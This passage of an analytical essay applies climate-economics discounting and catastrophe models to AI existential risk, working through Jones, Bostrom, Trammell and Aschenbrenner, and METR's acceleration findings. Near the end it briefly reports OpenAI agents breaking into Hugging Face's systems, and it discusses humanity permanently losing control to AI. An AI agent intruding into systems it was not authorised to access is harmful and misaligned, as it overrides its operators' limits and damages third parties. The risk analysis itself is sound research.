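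Wealth may also make people less vulnerable, since they can afford air conditioning, better buildings and crops suited to the new climate. Tol's *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* contains 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. About 82 percent of them assume that vulnerability stays the same as countries develop, and 17 percent assume that it falls. The estimates that assume it falls are lower by 124 dollars per tonne of carbon, or about 34 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. That is a substantial difference compared with the average of all the estimates, 411 dollars per tonne of carbon, although the papers also differ in other ways.

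This is good evidence that, on central estimates, our descendants will be richer, but it is weaker evidence about the bad cases. Economists infer these losses from how economies have responded to fairly small temperature changes, and nobody has observed a modern economy after a collapse of the Atlantic circulation.

In February 2026 the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published a report based on the views of 68 climate scientists. According to Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026), the report concluded that economic models miss cascading failures that could undermine growth. Climate scientists are well placed to judge whether such failures could begin, but they have less expertise in how economies would respond. Their warning is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it does not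 establish how likely it is.

Growth discounting also weakens well before people become poorer than today. With a loss of 40 percent and η at 2, an extra dollar in 2100 is worth 2.8 times as much as it would be without climate damage. The growth term in the Ramsey rule falls from 4 percent a year to about 2.6 percent. People would still have a reason to leave some costs to their descendants, but a weaker one than a forecast without climate damage implies.

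Global averages also hide how unevenly the damage is spread. In the model of Dietz and colleagues, the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide tends to be highest in hot and poor regions such as South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, while some cold countries gain. A world that is 2.6 times richer on average could therefore include countries that have grown very little, whose people would need money from richer countries to pay for sea walls or new farmland.

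## 2023 to 2026: where the climate precedent carries over to AI

Climate economists usually assume that consumption will grow by about 2 percent a year. Some people expect advanced AI, meaning systems that could do most of the work people do, including research, to bring growth of 30 percent a year or more. Many people who build AI also think it could end very badly. *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture by the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh that the Australian Treasury published in 2026, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

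Growth discounting looks much stronger at 30 percent growth than it ever did for climate change. Suppose that δ is 1 percent and η is 1.5. The Ramsey rule then gives

r = 1% + 1.5 × 30% = 46%

If the boom began today, people in ten years would consume about 20 times as much as they do now. A dollar lost then would count for about one cent, so spending a dollar today to prevent damage in year ten would make sense only if it prevented about 100 dollars' worth. For harm that money can repair, waiting would nearly always be better.

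But the harm may occur before the boom starts. If growth is still 2 percent, the discount rate r is 4 percent and a dollar lost in year two counts for 92 cents. People harmed then are barely richer than people today, even if the survivors later become much richer.

Who is harmed also matters, because some people may not get richer even when the average person does. The table applies the rule to three people who each lose a dollar ten years into the boom.

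| What has happened to the person's consumption | r | The dollar counts for |
|---|---|---|
| It has grown by 30% a year | 46% | 1 cent |
| It has not changed | 1% | 90 cents |
| It has halved | −9.4% | 2.56 dollars |

Schelling made a similar point about climate policy, whose beneficiaries might be richer than their own ancestors but poorer than the people paying for it. With AI, that gap could open within a decade. If AI makes its owners rich and puts other people out of work, the owners' wealth is a reason to discount those people's losses only if the owners share it. This calculation applies the climate formula to faster growth, and none of the economists discussed below makes it.

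### What a boom cannot replace

Faster growth also strengthens the relative price effect, by which scarce goods become more valuable as other goods become plentiful. If σ is 0.5 and the supply of the scarce good stays constant, its relative price rises by 60 percent a year at 30 percent growth. That is more than the discount rate of 46 percent, so losing the good later is worse than losing it now. The table shows the present value of a loss in year ten that would be worth a dollar at today's prices.

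| σ | Rise in relative price | Net discount rate | The loss counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 46% | 1 cent |
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 4.5 cents |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 20 cents |
| 0.5 | 60% | −14% | about 4 dollars |

(The last figure falls to about 3.70 dollars if the good starts at 1 percent of the value of consumption and one allows for its growing share.)

The result depends heavily on σ. The price rises faster than the discount rate only if σ is below about 0.65, and Drupp's estimates for nature start at around 2. AI might also invent substitutes quickly, which would raise σ. So the things people value today won't necessarily all be irreplaceable in a boom. Applying the formula to AI is an inference from climate economics, and nobody has measured σ for the things AI might take away, such as people's control over their own governments.

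Human life is a clearer case. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, sets the wellbeing of a dead person at zero and writes u(c) for the wellbeing of someone who consumes c. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

American estimates put a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, and average consumption is about 40,000 dollars, so v is currently about 6.

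When η is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. With v at 6, infinite consumption would raise a person's yearly wellbeing by only a sixth if η is 2, and by a third if η is 1.5. A year of life therefore keeps its value in a boom, while a dollar loses nearly all of its. In the example with 46 percent discounting, a dollar lost in year ten counts for one cent, but a year of life lost then counts for about 14 percent more than one lost today. Jones doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from his assumptions. Weitzman's suggestion of subtracting climate harm directly from wellbeing likewise kept the harm from counting for less as people grew richer.

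### How much risk is growth worth?

In Jones's simplest model, people can use AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by a share g and carries a chance h of killing everyone. They should continue for as long as

h · v(c) ≤ g

If g is 10 percent and h is 1 percent, people should stop when v reaches 10. With η at 1, v rises so slowly that this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the chance that everyone has died is about a third. With η at 2, v reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the chance that everyone has died is 4 percent. If h is 2 percent, people should not start at all, because v is already above 5. Jones says he made up these values of h to illustrate the trade-off.

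In a richer version of the model, AI arrives once, with a single chance of extinction. Jones calculates the largest chance worth taking, so he doesn't have to guess the actual risk. He assumes that without AI, growth is 2 percent and people live for 100 years on average. In the last column, AI also doubles their lifespan.

| η | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and doubled lifespan |
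|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A higher η weakened the case for protecting the future in the dispute over Stern's review, but it strengthens the case for caution about AI, because people are risking their lives for extra consumption that would do little for them. Someone who uses a high η to argue that rich descendants will hardly notice AI's damage cannot also argue that their riches justify a large risk of extinction. Jones does not discuss the climate dispute, so this comparison is an inference too.

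The exception for longer lives matters because extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer, so they can offset a risk of death in a way that extra consumption cannot. Giving the future more weight can strengthen this exception. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that later lives count for nearly as much as present ones, the largest acceptable risk with η at 2 and infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if they double. A Stern-like concern for future generations therefore doesn't automatically favour caution about AI.

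But these figures compare using AI now with never using it, much as Nordhaus's wrinkle compared paying today with never paying. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while people can still lower the risk. In his example, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, so a year's delay means that about 0.5 percent of the population die who would otherwise have lived. On that basis alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point, which is possible even when the total risk is well below 29 percent.

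### Wealth and disaster from the same source

The case for leaving costs to richer descendants also assumes that they will be richer whatever happens. That assumption is fairly good under central estimates of climate damage, but much less safe for AI. Jones points out that the AI most able to raise living standards also seems the most likely to threaten human survival. An economist who discounts the harm at 46 percent is using the growth rate of a world without the disaster.

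Weitzman's insurance argument shows how much a small chance of disaster can matter. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the boom goes well and a 1 percent chance that a disaster leaves the survivors with a tenth of today's consumption. With η at 1.5, a dollar in the bad case is worth about 32 times as much as a dollar today, before discounting for pure time preference. With ten years of that discounting, the average value of a future dollar is about 30 cents, compared with one cent if the boom were certain. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, the average rises to 1.44 dollars.

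The argument that richer descendants can pay assumes that there will be descendants. If a disaster would kill everyone, the risk gives people a reason to spend their money now instead of investing it for later generations. Growiec and Prettner (2025) study this effect in *The Paradox of Doom* and list both climate tipping points and advanced AI among the dangers to which it applies.

They begin with an individual who cares only about himself. If the yearly chance of his own death is m and the yearly chance of human extinction is M, wellbeing one year later keeps the weight

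(1 − m)(1 − M)

Both risks make him impatient, and he has no reason to distinguish between them. But for a parent who cares equally about descendants, the weight is 1 − M if births keep the population constant. Children make up for the risk of the parent's own death, because somebody will still be there to enjoy what the parent saves, but they cannot make up for the risk that everybody dies.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to think extinction is more likely will become less patient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. Suppose that every year of survival is equally good and that M is the annual risk of extinction. The future is worth 1/M years, which is 1,000 years if M is 0.1 percent and 100 years if M is 1 percent. Removing a one-off extra risk of 1 percent is therefore worth ten years in the safer world but only one year in the more dangerous one.

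The climate catastrophe models of the 1990s also contained this effect, and an opposite one when people can reduce the hazard. Growiec and Prettner likewise allow an exception, which can be very large, for measures that people believe will work. If a measure permanently lowers M from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, it makes the future worth ten times as much. The value of survival therefore depends partly on whether the danger will pass, and their paradox is a better explanation of why frightened people might do nothing than a justification for doing nothing.

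### Paying before the deadline

The third requirement is that people can still buy the remedy later. Comparisons between climate change and AI often start with this requirement. The blog post *Is AI safety the new climate change?* (Dahlgren), for example, compares climate tipping points with the point at which AI systems start to improve themselves. The comparison is loose, since climate scientists can estimate the temperature at which an ice sheet tips, and nobody has a similar estimate for AI. But the sequencing objection applies even without a sharp threshold, as long as some protection has to be in place before the harm.

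Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works out what such a protection is worth. He says that the same framework could apply to climate change. People live through a period of, say, ten years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. Money spent during the period lowers that chance, and money spent afterwards does nothing. If s is the share of income that they should spend, then

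s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. If the risk is 1 percent and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the product of the three numbers is 1.8 percent, so people should spend nearly 2 percent of their income each year on reducing the risk.

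His full model lets the effectiveness of spending vary with the amount spent. In the main case the risk is 1 percent. Spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would eliminate a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

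Jones's calculation doesn't count future generations. Like Weitzman's rough calculation for 10°C of warming, it values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's output per person. The Australian Treasury lecture compares Jones's result with Weitzman's dismal theorem, but notes that Jones doesn't rely on the theorem. His estimate is also finite, because he puts a fixed value on each life.

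It matters how soon the deadline comes:

| Years until the risk arrives | Best spending each year | Total, in years of output | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0.8 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 2.0 | 0.62% |

With less time, people should spend slightly more each year but will still end up with more risk. Even this is probably optimistic, because in the model a rushed programme works as well as a slow one with the same total spending. Safety research may be as hard to hurry as the emissions cuts that Ha-Duong and colleagues studied.

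The climate precedent is weakest on whether spending would reduce the risk from AI. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, and optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small, or money did little to reduce it, or both. People therefore need to know of something worth funding, as well as that a deadline exists. This is easier for climate policy, because cutting emissions is known to limit warming.

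### Learning before it is too late to stop

Another way to prepare is to introduce AI slowly and learn from what happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine a technology that grows faster than the one it replaces but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot abandon it. In their modest example, schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

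Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none will come. If μ is the probability that a disaster will eventually come and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). With μ at 20 percent and λ at 10 percent a year, ten years without a disaster lower μ to about 8 percent. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to expand to others as μ falls. This extends Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument for preserving a valley to a technology that spreads through many industries.

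As with the valley, the information has to arrive whether or not people commit themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster is equally likely however many industries use the technology, and argue that people can discover many of its misuses without adopting it widely. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose a way to learn on a small scale. A regulator decides whether to allow an AI system's immediate release or require a contained trial, then uses any trial results to approve or withdraw the system. Regulators can't use a trial to find dangers that appear only after wide release, just as nobody can test an ice sheet's threshold without risking the ice sheet.

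Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. Suppose the new technology already produces 50 percent more than the old one, which grows by 1 percent a year. The discount rate is 5 percent, μ and λ are both 10 percent, and an industry that adopts the new technology has an even chance of being unable to return to the old one. If the new technology grows by 2 percent a year, an industry should adopt it as long as the yearly damage from a disaster would be less than 2.5 times what the technology produces there. If it grows by 4 percent, the limit drops to 1.5 times. Faster growth makes the technology more powerful, and so more harmful if it goes wrong. It also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

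This result depends on the model's assumption that people value an extra dollar equally however rich they are. In the Ramsey rule, this means η is zero, so r − g equals δ − g and shrinks as growth rises. With η above 1, r − g would rise with growth, and damage that money can repair would matter less in a fast-growing economy. The paradox is therefore more convincing for losses that wealth cannot replace. The model also requires a discount rate above the technology's growth rate, so it cannot describe permanent growth of 30 percent at ordinary discount rates. The argument for learning before making an irreversible choice doesn't depend on either assumption.

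Keeping options open also has a downside, as it did in climate policy. If AI would cure diseases, people who die during a delay cannot benefit. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that the case for keeping options open is "overwhelmingly strong" for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. That conclusion seems hasty, because the strength of the case depends on how many lives would be lost to a delay and how much people would learn from it.

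The Australian Treasury lecture draws a distinction that favours acting earlier on AI than on climate change. Late action can still save humanity from many environmental harms and some pandemics, but this is much less true of disasters that happen too quickly for institutions to respond. Slowly melting ice sheets fit this distinction, but the Atlantic circulation and coral reefs fit it much less well.

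### The case for going faster

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the best argument against caution. It accepts that the danger is real but argues that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm. Their argument resembles the most defensible version of the claim that richer descendants can pay, in which they use their wealth to prevent a disaster rather than repair the damage afterwards.

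They start with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Progress takes people through levels of technology, some more dangerous than others. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the total risk of passing through it. If the danger never fades, a catastrophe is certain eventually at any speed. If it does fade, moving through the dangerous levels faster improves the chance of survival. Stopping is the worst choice, because the risk from existing technology continues every year until a catastrophe happens.

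To explain why the danger might fade, they add a government that can give up consumption for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to

A^α · x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. In their main example α is 1 and β is 2. If people spend everything they can on consumption, doubling A doubles the risk. If they hold consumption steady and put all further gains into safety, doubling A halves it. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption means less to them and survival means more, so they eventually choose safety. The risk rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if η is above 1.

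They draw the environmental comparison themselves, noting that economists had already used similar reasoning to explain why pollution might rise and then fall as countries develop. They also mention the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over the discount rate, because raising the level of technology affects safety policy in much the same way as lowering that rate. Someone who wants governments to protect the future can therefore hope that growth will lead them to do so, without anyone having to be persuaded to be more patient.

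In the example, with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent today, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Suppose yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, and policy doesn't change. Doubling the speed then multiplies total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, speed doesn't affect total risk. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises total risk by 41 percent, and if ζ is 0.5, it lowers it by 29 percent. A good policy response makes faster progress more likely to reduce risk, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model exaggerates how cheaply one safety measure can cover several dangerous projects.

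They also assume that governments choose the best policy, and acknowledge that bad enough policy could overturn the result. A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), restates the conclusion in terms of the growth rate that minimizes total risk, which is usually positive and may well be high. Below that rate, consumption and safety do not conflict, but faster growth above it increases both consumption and risk.

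### Does a deadline defeat the argument?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, people can buy safety whenever they want, and the risk falls immediately. The risk from carbon dioxide does not fall that quickly, and the risk from AI might not either if people cannot withdraw a system once copies have spread. The wealth from growth would then come too late to lower the risk, as in the sequencing objection.

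One of their own examples shows what happens when safety takes time. They suppose that safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, which faster technological progress does not speed up. The yearly risk after t years is

(1 + t)^k · (1 + t)^(−2)

where the first part is the danger from technology and the second is the protection. A higher k means faster progress. With k at 0.5, the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. With k at 1 or more, it is zero. Progress that outruns protection can therefore remove any chance of survival, even though people are getting richer all the time.

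A deadline doesn't always defeat the argument for going faster. When the danger comes from something that already exists, such as nuclear weapons, faster growth can bring wealth and safeguards sooner. But when it comes from AI systems that nobody has built yet, faster progress also brings the deadline closer. If dangerous systems are ten years away and a protection against them takes eight years to develop, doubling the speed of AI progress leaves only five years, so the protection must be developed at least 1.6 times as fast to be ready in time.

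AI may help them do so, since systems that speed up research could speed up safety research too. People can also postpone the deadline by not using a dangerous system until the protection is ready. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies, and in their model growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. A government could accept their argument and encourage technological progress in general, but still forbid the use of a particular AI system until its developers know how to control it.

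## 2023 to 2026: where AI's speed and discontinuity break the precedent

Climate economists argued mostly about damage after 2100, while some AI forecasters expect the events that worry them within about a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts that AI systems able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Others expect much slower progress, but even a forecast of 2040 would put the danger far closer than the loss of an ice sheet. This shorter timescale changes several parts of the climate argument, not all in the same direction.

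### A short delay and a permanent loss

Discount rates mattered so much in the dispute between Stern and his critics because they compound over a very long time. The table applies their rates to a dollar lost after shorter periods.

| Years until the loss | Counts for, at 1.4% | Counts for, at 6% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 cents | 0.25 cents | about 100 |
| 50 | 50 cents | 5 cents | 10 |
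| 20 | 76 cents | 30 cents | 2.5 |
| 5 | 93 cents | 74 cents | 1.26 |

Over a century, the choice of discount rate can change the present value of a future loss a hundredfold. Over five years, the difference is only about a quarter, which hardly matters when estimates of the risk itself differ by much more. Distance in time therefore can't justify leaving an AI disaster to the people of 2031, whichever side was right about discounting climate damage.

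Both rates assume ordinary growth. If a boom of 30 percent a year began at once, Stern's values would give a rate of 30.1 percent and his critics' values 62 percent, and their valuations of a harm five years away would differ almost fivefold. Nearly all of that gap comes from η. The difference in pure time preference alone would make the valuations differ by only about 10 percent. So a boom that arrives before the harm would make the dispute over how much a dollar matters to the rich important again, but not the dispute over whether later wellbeing counts for less.

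Pure time preference still matters a great deal for how long a loss lasts. Suppose that a disaster takes the same share of everyone's consumption each year. With η at 1, growth drops out, and a loss that lasts T years is as bad as

(1 − e^(−δT)) / δ

years of the same loss without discounting. If the loss is permanent, this becomes 1/δ.

| How long the loss lasts | Equivalent years, δ = 0.1% | Equivalent years, δ = 2% |
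|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 9 |
| 100 years | 95 | 43 |
| 1,000 years | 632 | 50 |
| Forever | 1,000 | 50 |

People with these two values of δ nearly agree on how much a bad decade matters, but differ twentyfold on how much a permanent loss matters. Suppose a safety measure lowers by one percentage point the chance of permanently losing a tenth of consumption. The measure is worth about 5 percent of one year's consumption if δ is 2 percent, and about 65 percent if δ is 0.1 percent.

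A higher η shortens the equivalent time for losses of consumption. With δ at 2 percent and η at 2, a permanent loss is as bad as 25 years of the same loss if the economy grows at 2 percent, and about three years if it grows at 30 percent. But if people lose something that wealth doesn't make up for, such as control over their own government, the equivalent time stays at 1/δ however fast the economy grows.

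The two values of δ produce estimates of a permanent loss that differ by a factor of about 900 if the loss starts in 200 years, but by a factor of 22 if it starts in five. The earlier start removes most of the old disagreement, and nearly all of what remains is about how much weight to give people in the distant future.

### Who pays when the delay is short

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population each year, so about 96 percent of the people alive today will still be alive in five years. If they pay for protection against a disaster in 2031, they will get most of the benefit themselves.

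This removes the fairness argument for growth discounting, which compared poor ancestors with rich descendants. Impatience is also easier to defend than it was for climate change, because the people who discount the loss are mostly the people who will suffer it. But ordinary impatience makes little difference over so short a time.

Fairness between people alive now matters more instead. Jones points out that a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth more to people who consume more, so rich people should be warier of gambling with their lives. In his simplest model, an average American should refuse AI that brings 10 percent growth at a 2 percent yearly risk of killing everyone. But with η at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much, so that person should accept it.

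Old and sick people also have less to lose from a gamble on AI and less time to wait for better odds. A cautious policy chosen by healthy people in rich countries could go against the interests of others, provided they would actually share in the gains. This is a serious objection to delaying AI, and it has no close equivalent in climate policy, where delaying action usually hurts poor people most.

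Unborn people still have a stake in a permanent loss, but according to the Australian Treasury lecture, they cannot vote, buy insurance or pay anyone to protect them. They are the main beneficiaries of climate policy. With AI, even people who care only about themselves and their contemporaries may have enough reason to pay to reduce the risk.

### The price of waiting

Stern thought that avoiding most climate damage would cost about 1 percent of output and that the economy would keep growing. AI is different if the same step brings both the wealth and the danger, because postponing the danger then postpones the wealth too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger, has tried to calculate the losses from such a delay.

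Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. If it cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives them more years of life when

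(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

That comparison allows only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk at a rate r. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. His solution implies that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

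(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table gives some of the resulting waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

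Waits are longest when research moves at a moderate speed. They are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and often short when it is very slow, because waiting gains little.

These figures depend heavily on one simplification. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent a year, which is one divided by the 40 years people have left. But most of those deaths will come late, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a current rate of only 0.76 percent. With that rate in his formula, the best wait for an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. Even at 1 percent, which partly allows for today's population growing older, it is more than eight years. His argument that waiting leads to deaths still holds, but the conclusion that the best delays are usually modest becomes much weaker.

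A high rate of pure time preference, δ, was a reason to delay protection in the climate dispute, but here it is a reason for caution. When Bostrom discounts later years of life at 3 percent, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by only 1 percent a year, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Discounting reduces the value of the centuries of extra life that make people want to hurry, while a death at launch comes soon and keeps most of its weight. The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want to reach that better life sooner.

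Bostrom's calculations can justify very large risks. In a version with 3 percent discounting, some aversion to risk and a life twice as good afterwards, a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year is worth taking once it reaches 17.9 percent. The mathematician Olle Häggström takes Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, as a case for speeding up AI, a position that his *Full speed ahead* calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom said in the online discussion of the paper that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

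When future generations count, a much smaller reduction in extinction risk is enough to justify delay. If every year after a successful launch is equally good and wellbeing is discounted at a rate of δ a year, a year's delay loses at most a share δ of the future's value. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points when δ is 0.1 percent, or about 2 points when δ is 2 percent. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best when future generations count, if they made extinction less likely.

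But other dangers continue during a delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs them against the risk of deploying AGI. In his model, people should deploy it once safety is improving only as fast as those other dangers accumulate. He was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

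Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built a highly capable system, when they can study the system itself and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent a year for the next year. The risk falls by nearly half over those 1.3 years, compared with less than 7 percent over the same length of time before the system is built, when the rate is 5 percent a year. In one case, with an initial risk of 20 percent and the technology five years away, the best plan is to build the system immediately if possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

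Like the climate policy ramp, this plan postpones effort because the same effort achieves more later. But Bostrom chose those rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. The plan also fails if developers hurry and then don't pause. He notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a pause of 1.3 years would use up its lead well before the pause ended.

### When nobody is left to respond

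Governments, engineers and taxpayers can still respond to the damage after the Atlantic circulation or an ice sheet tips, but some AI disasters might leave nobody able to respond.

The Australian Treasury lecture expresses the difference by adding a survival term to the usual formula for wellbeing:

W = E ∫ e^(−δt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

Here S is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Most climate damage lowers consumption, c, in some years, and people can raise it again. Extinction sets S to 0 in every later year, so no amount of consumption makes a difference.

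People could also survive but permanently lose control to AI systems. S would stay at 1, but much of the climate economics would not apply. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, for example, the planner limits the loss from tipping by cutting emissions sharply afterwards. If people no longer make the important decisions, no planner can respond this way, and such a model would underestimate the loss.

The usual responses to climate damage, such as saving more or moving inland, can't help people who are dead or powerless. Those people also can't learn from the first such disaster, so the sequencing objection applies especially strongly. All the protection must be in place beforehand and work the first time.

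Many AI harms, by contrast, leave a society that can respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People discovered the attack and dealt with it, and OpenAI then put more work into safety. Society can also respond to fraud, lost jobs and most cyberattacks, and money can repair much of the damage. The argument for waiting until people are richer still has some force for these harms, and small incidents may teach people how to prevent larger ones.

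### How well people can see the deadline

Climate scientists are very unsure about some thresholds, especially that of the Atlantic circulation. But they know the physics of greenhouse gases, have evidence of abrupt changes in the distant past, and can measure how warm the planet is. AI researchers have no earlier case to study and no equivalent of global temperature to measure.

Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that one more point on an AI test may represent a tiny improvement or an enormous one, whereas one more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra warmth wherever one starts. Test scores can rank AI systems but can't show how much better one is than another, so they can't establish whether progress is accelerating or how far the best systems are from a dangerous threshold. Dahlgren, who otherwise stresses the similarities between the two problems, also finds it striking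 that people understand the effects of advanced AI less well than those of climate change.

The best recent evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In 2026 it spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

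This resembles the feedback in an ice sheet, where melting causes faster melting, but outsiders can't check the measurement. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about that either.

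METR's report surprised even people who expected fast progress. Three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model put the chance of such a large acceleration from AI by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. They now forecast a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method. They call METR's report the biggest single reason for the change, so the new forecasts are not independent evidence that METR is right.

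Other forecasters also underestimated progress. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a model released soon afterwards had already reached about 12 hours, and concludes that her forecast was much too low. But the margin of error on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

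These mistakes are a reason to take early dates seriously, but they don't show that the next forecast will also be too slow. Still, a policy doesn't need an exact date. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. Suppose a safety project must finish before such AI arrives, and someone gives this forecast only a one in five chance of being right and otherwise expects no such AI before 2028. A project begun in November 2026 and lasting more than 14 months would still have a 7 to 13 percent chance of finishing too late.

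Ha-Duong and colleagues likewise found that uncertainty justified more early cuts in emissions. Their result applies to AI only if early spending works. If nobody yet knows which research will help, an uncertain deadline is a stronger reason to find out quickly than to spend a lot right away.

### Letting AI do the safety work

Advocates of waiting have a better argument with AI than they had with climate change. Later generations would have more money and probably better technology for cutting emissions, but later AI developers may have systems that do safety research faster than any human team could. Research on today's models could also prove useless if dangerous systems work differently. Spending most of the safety budget later might therefore achieve more.

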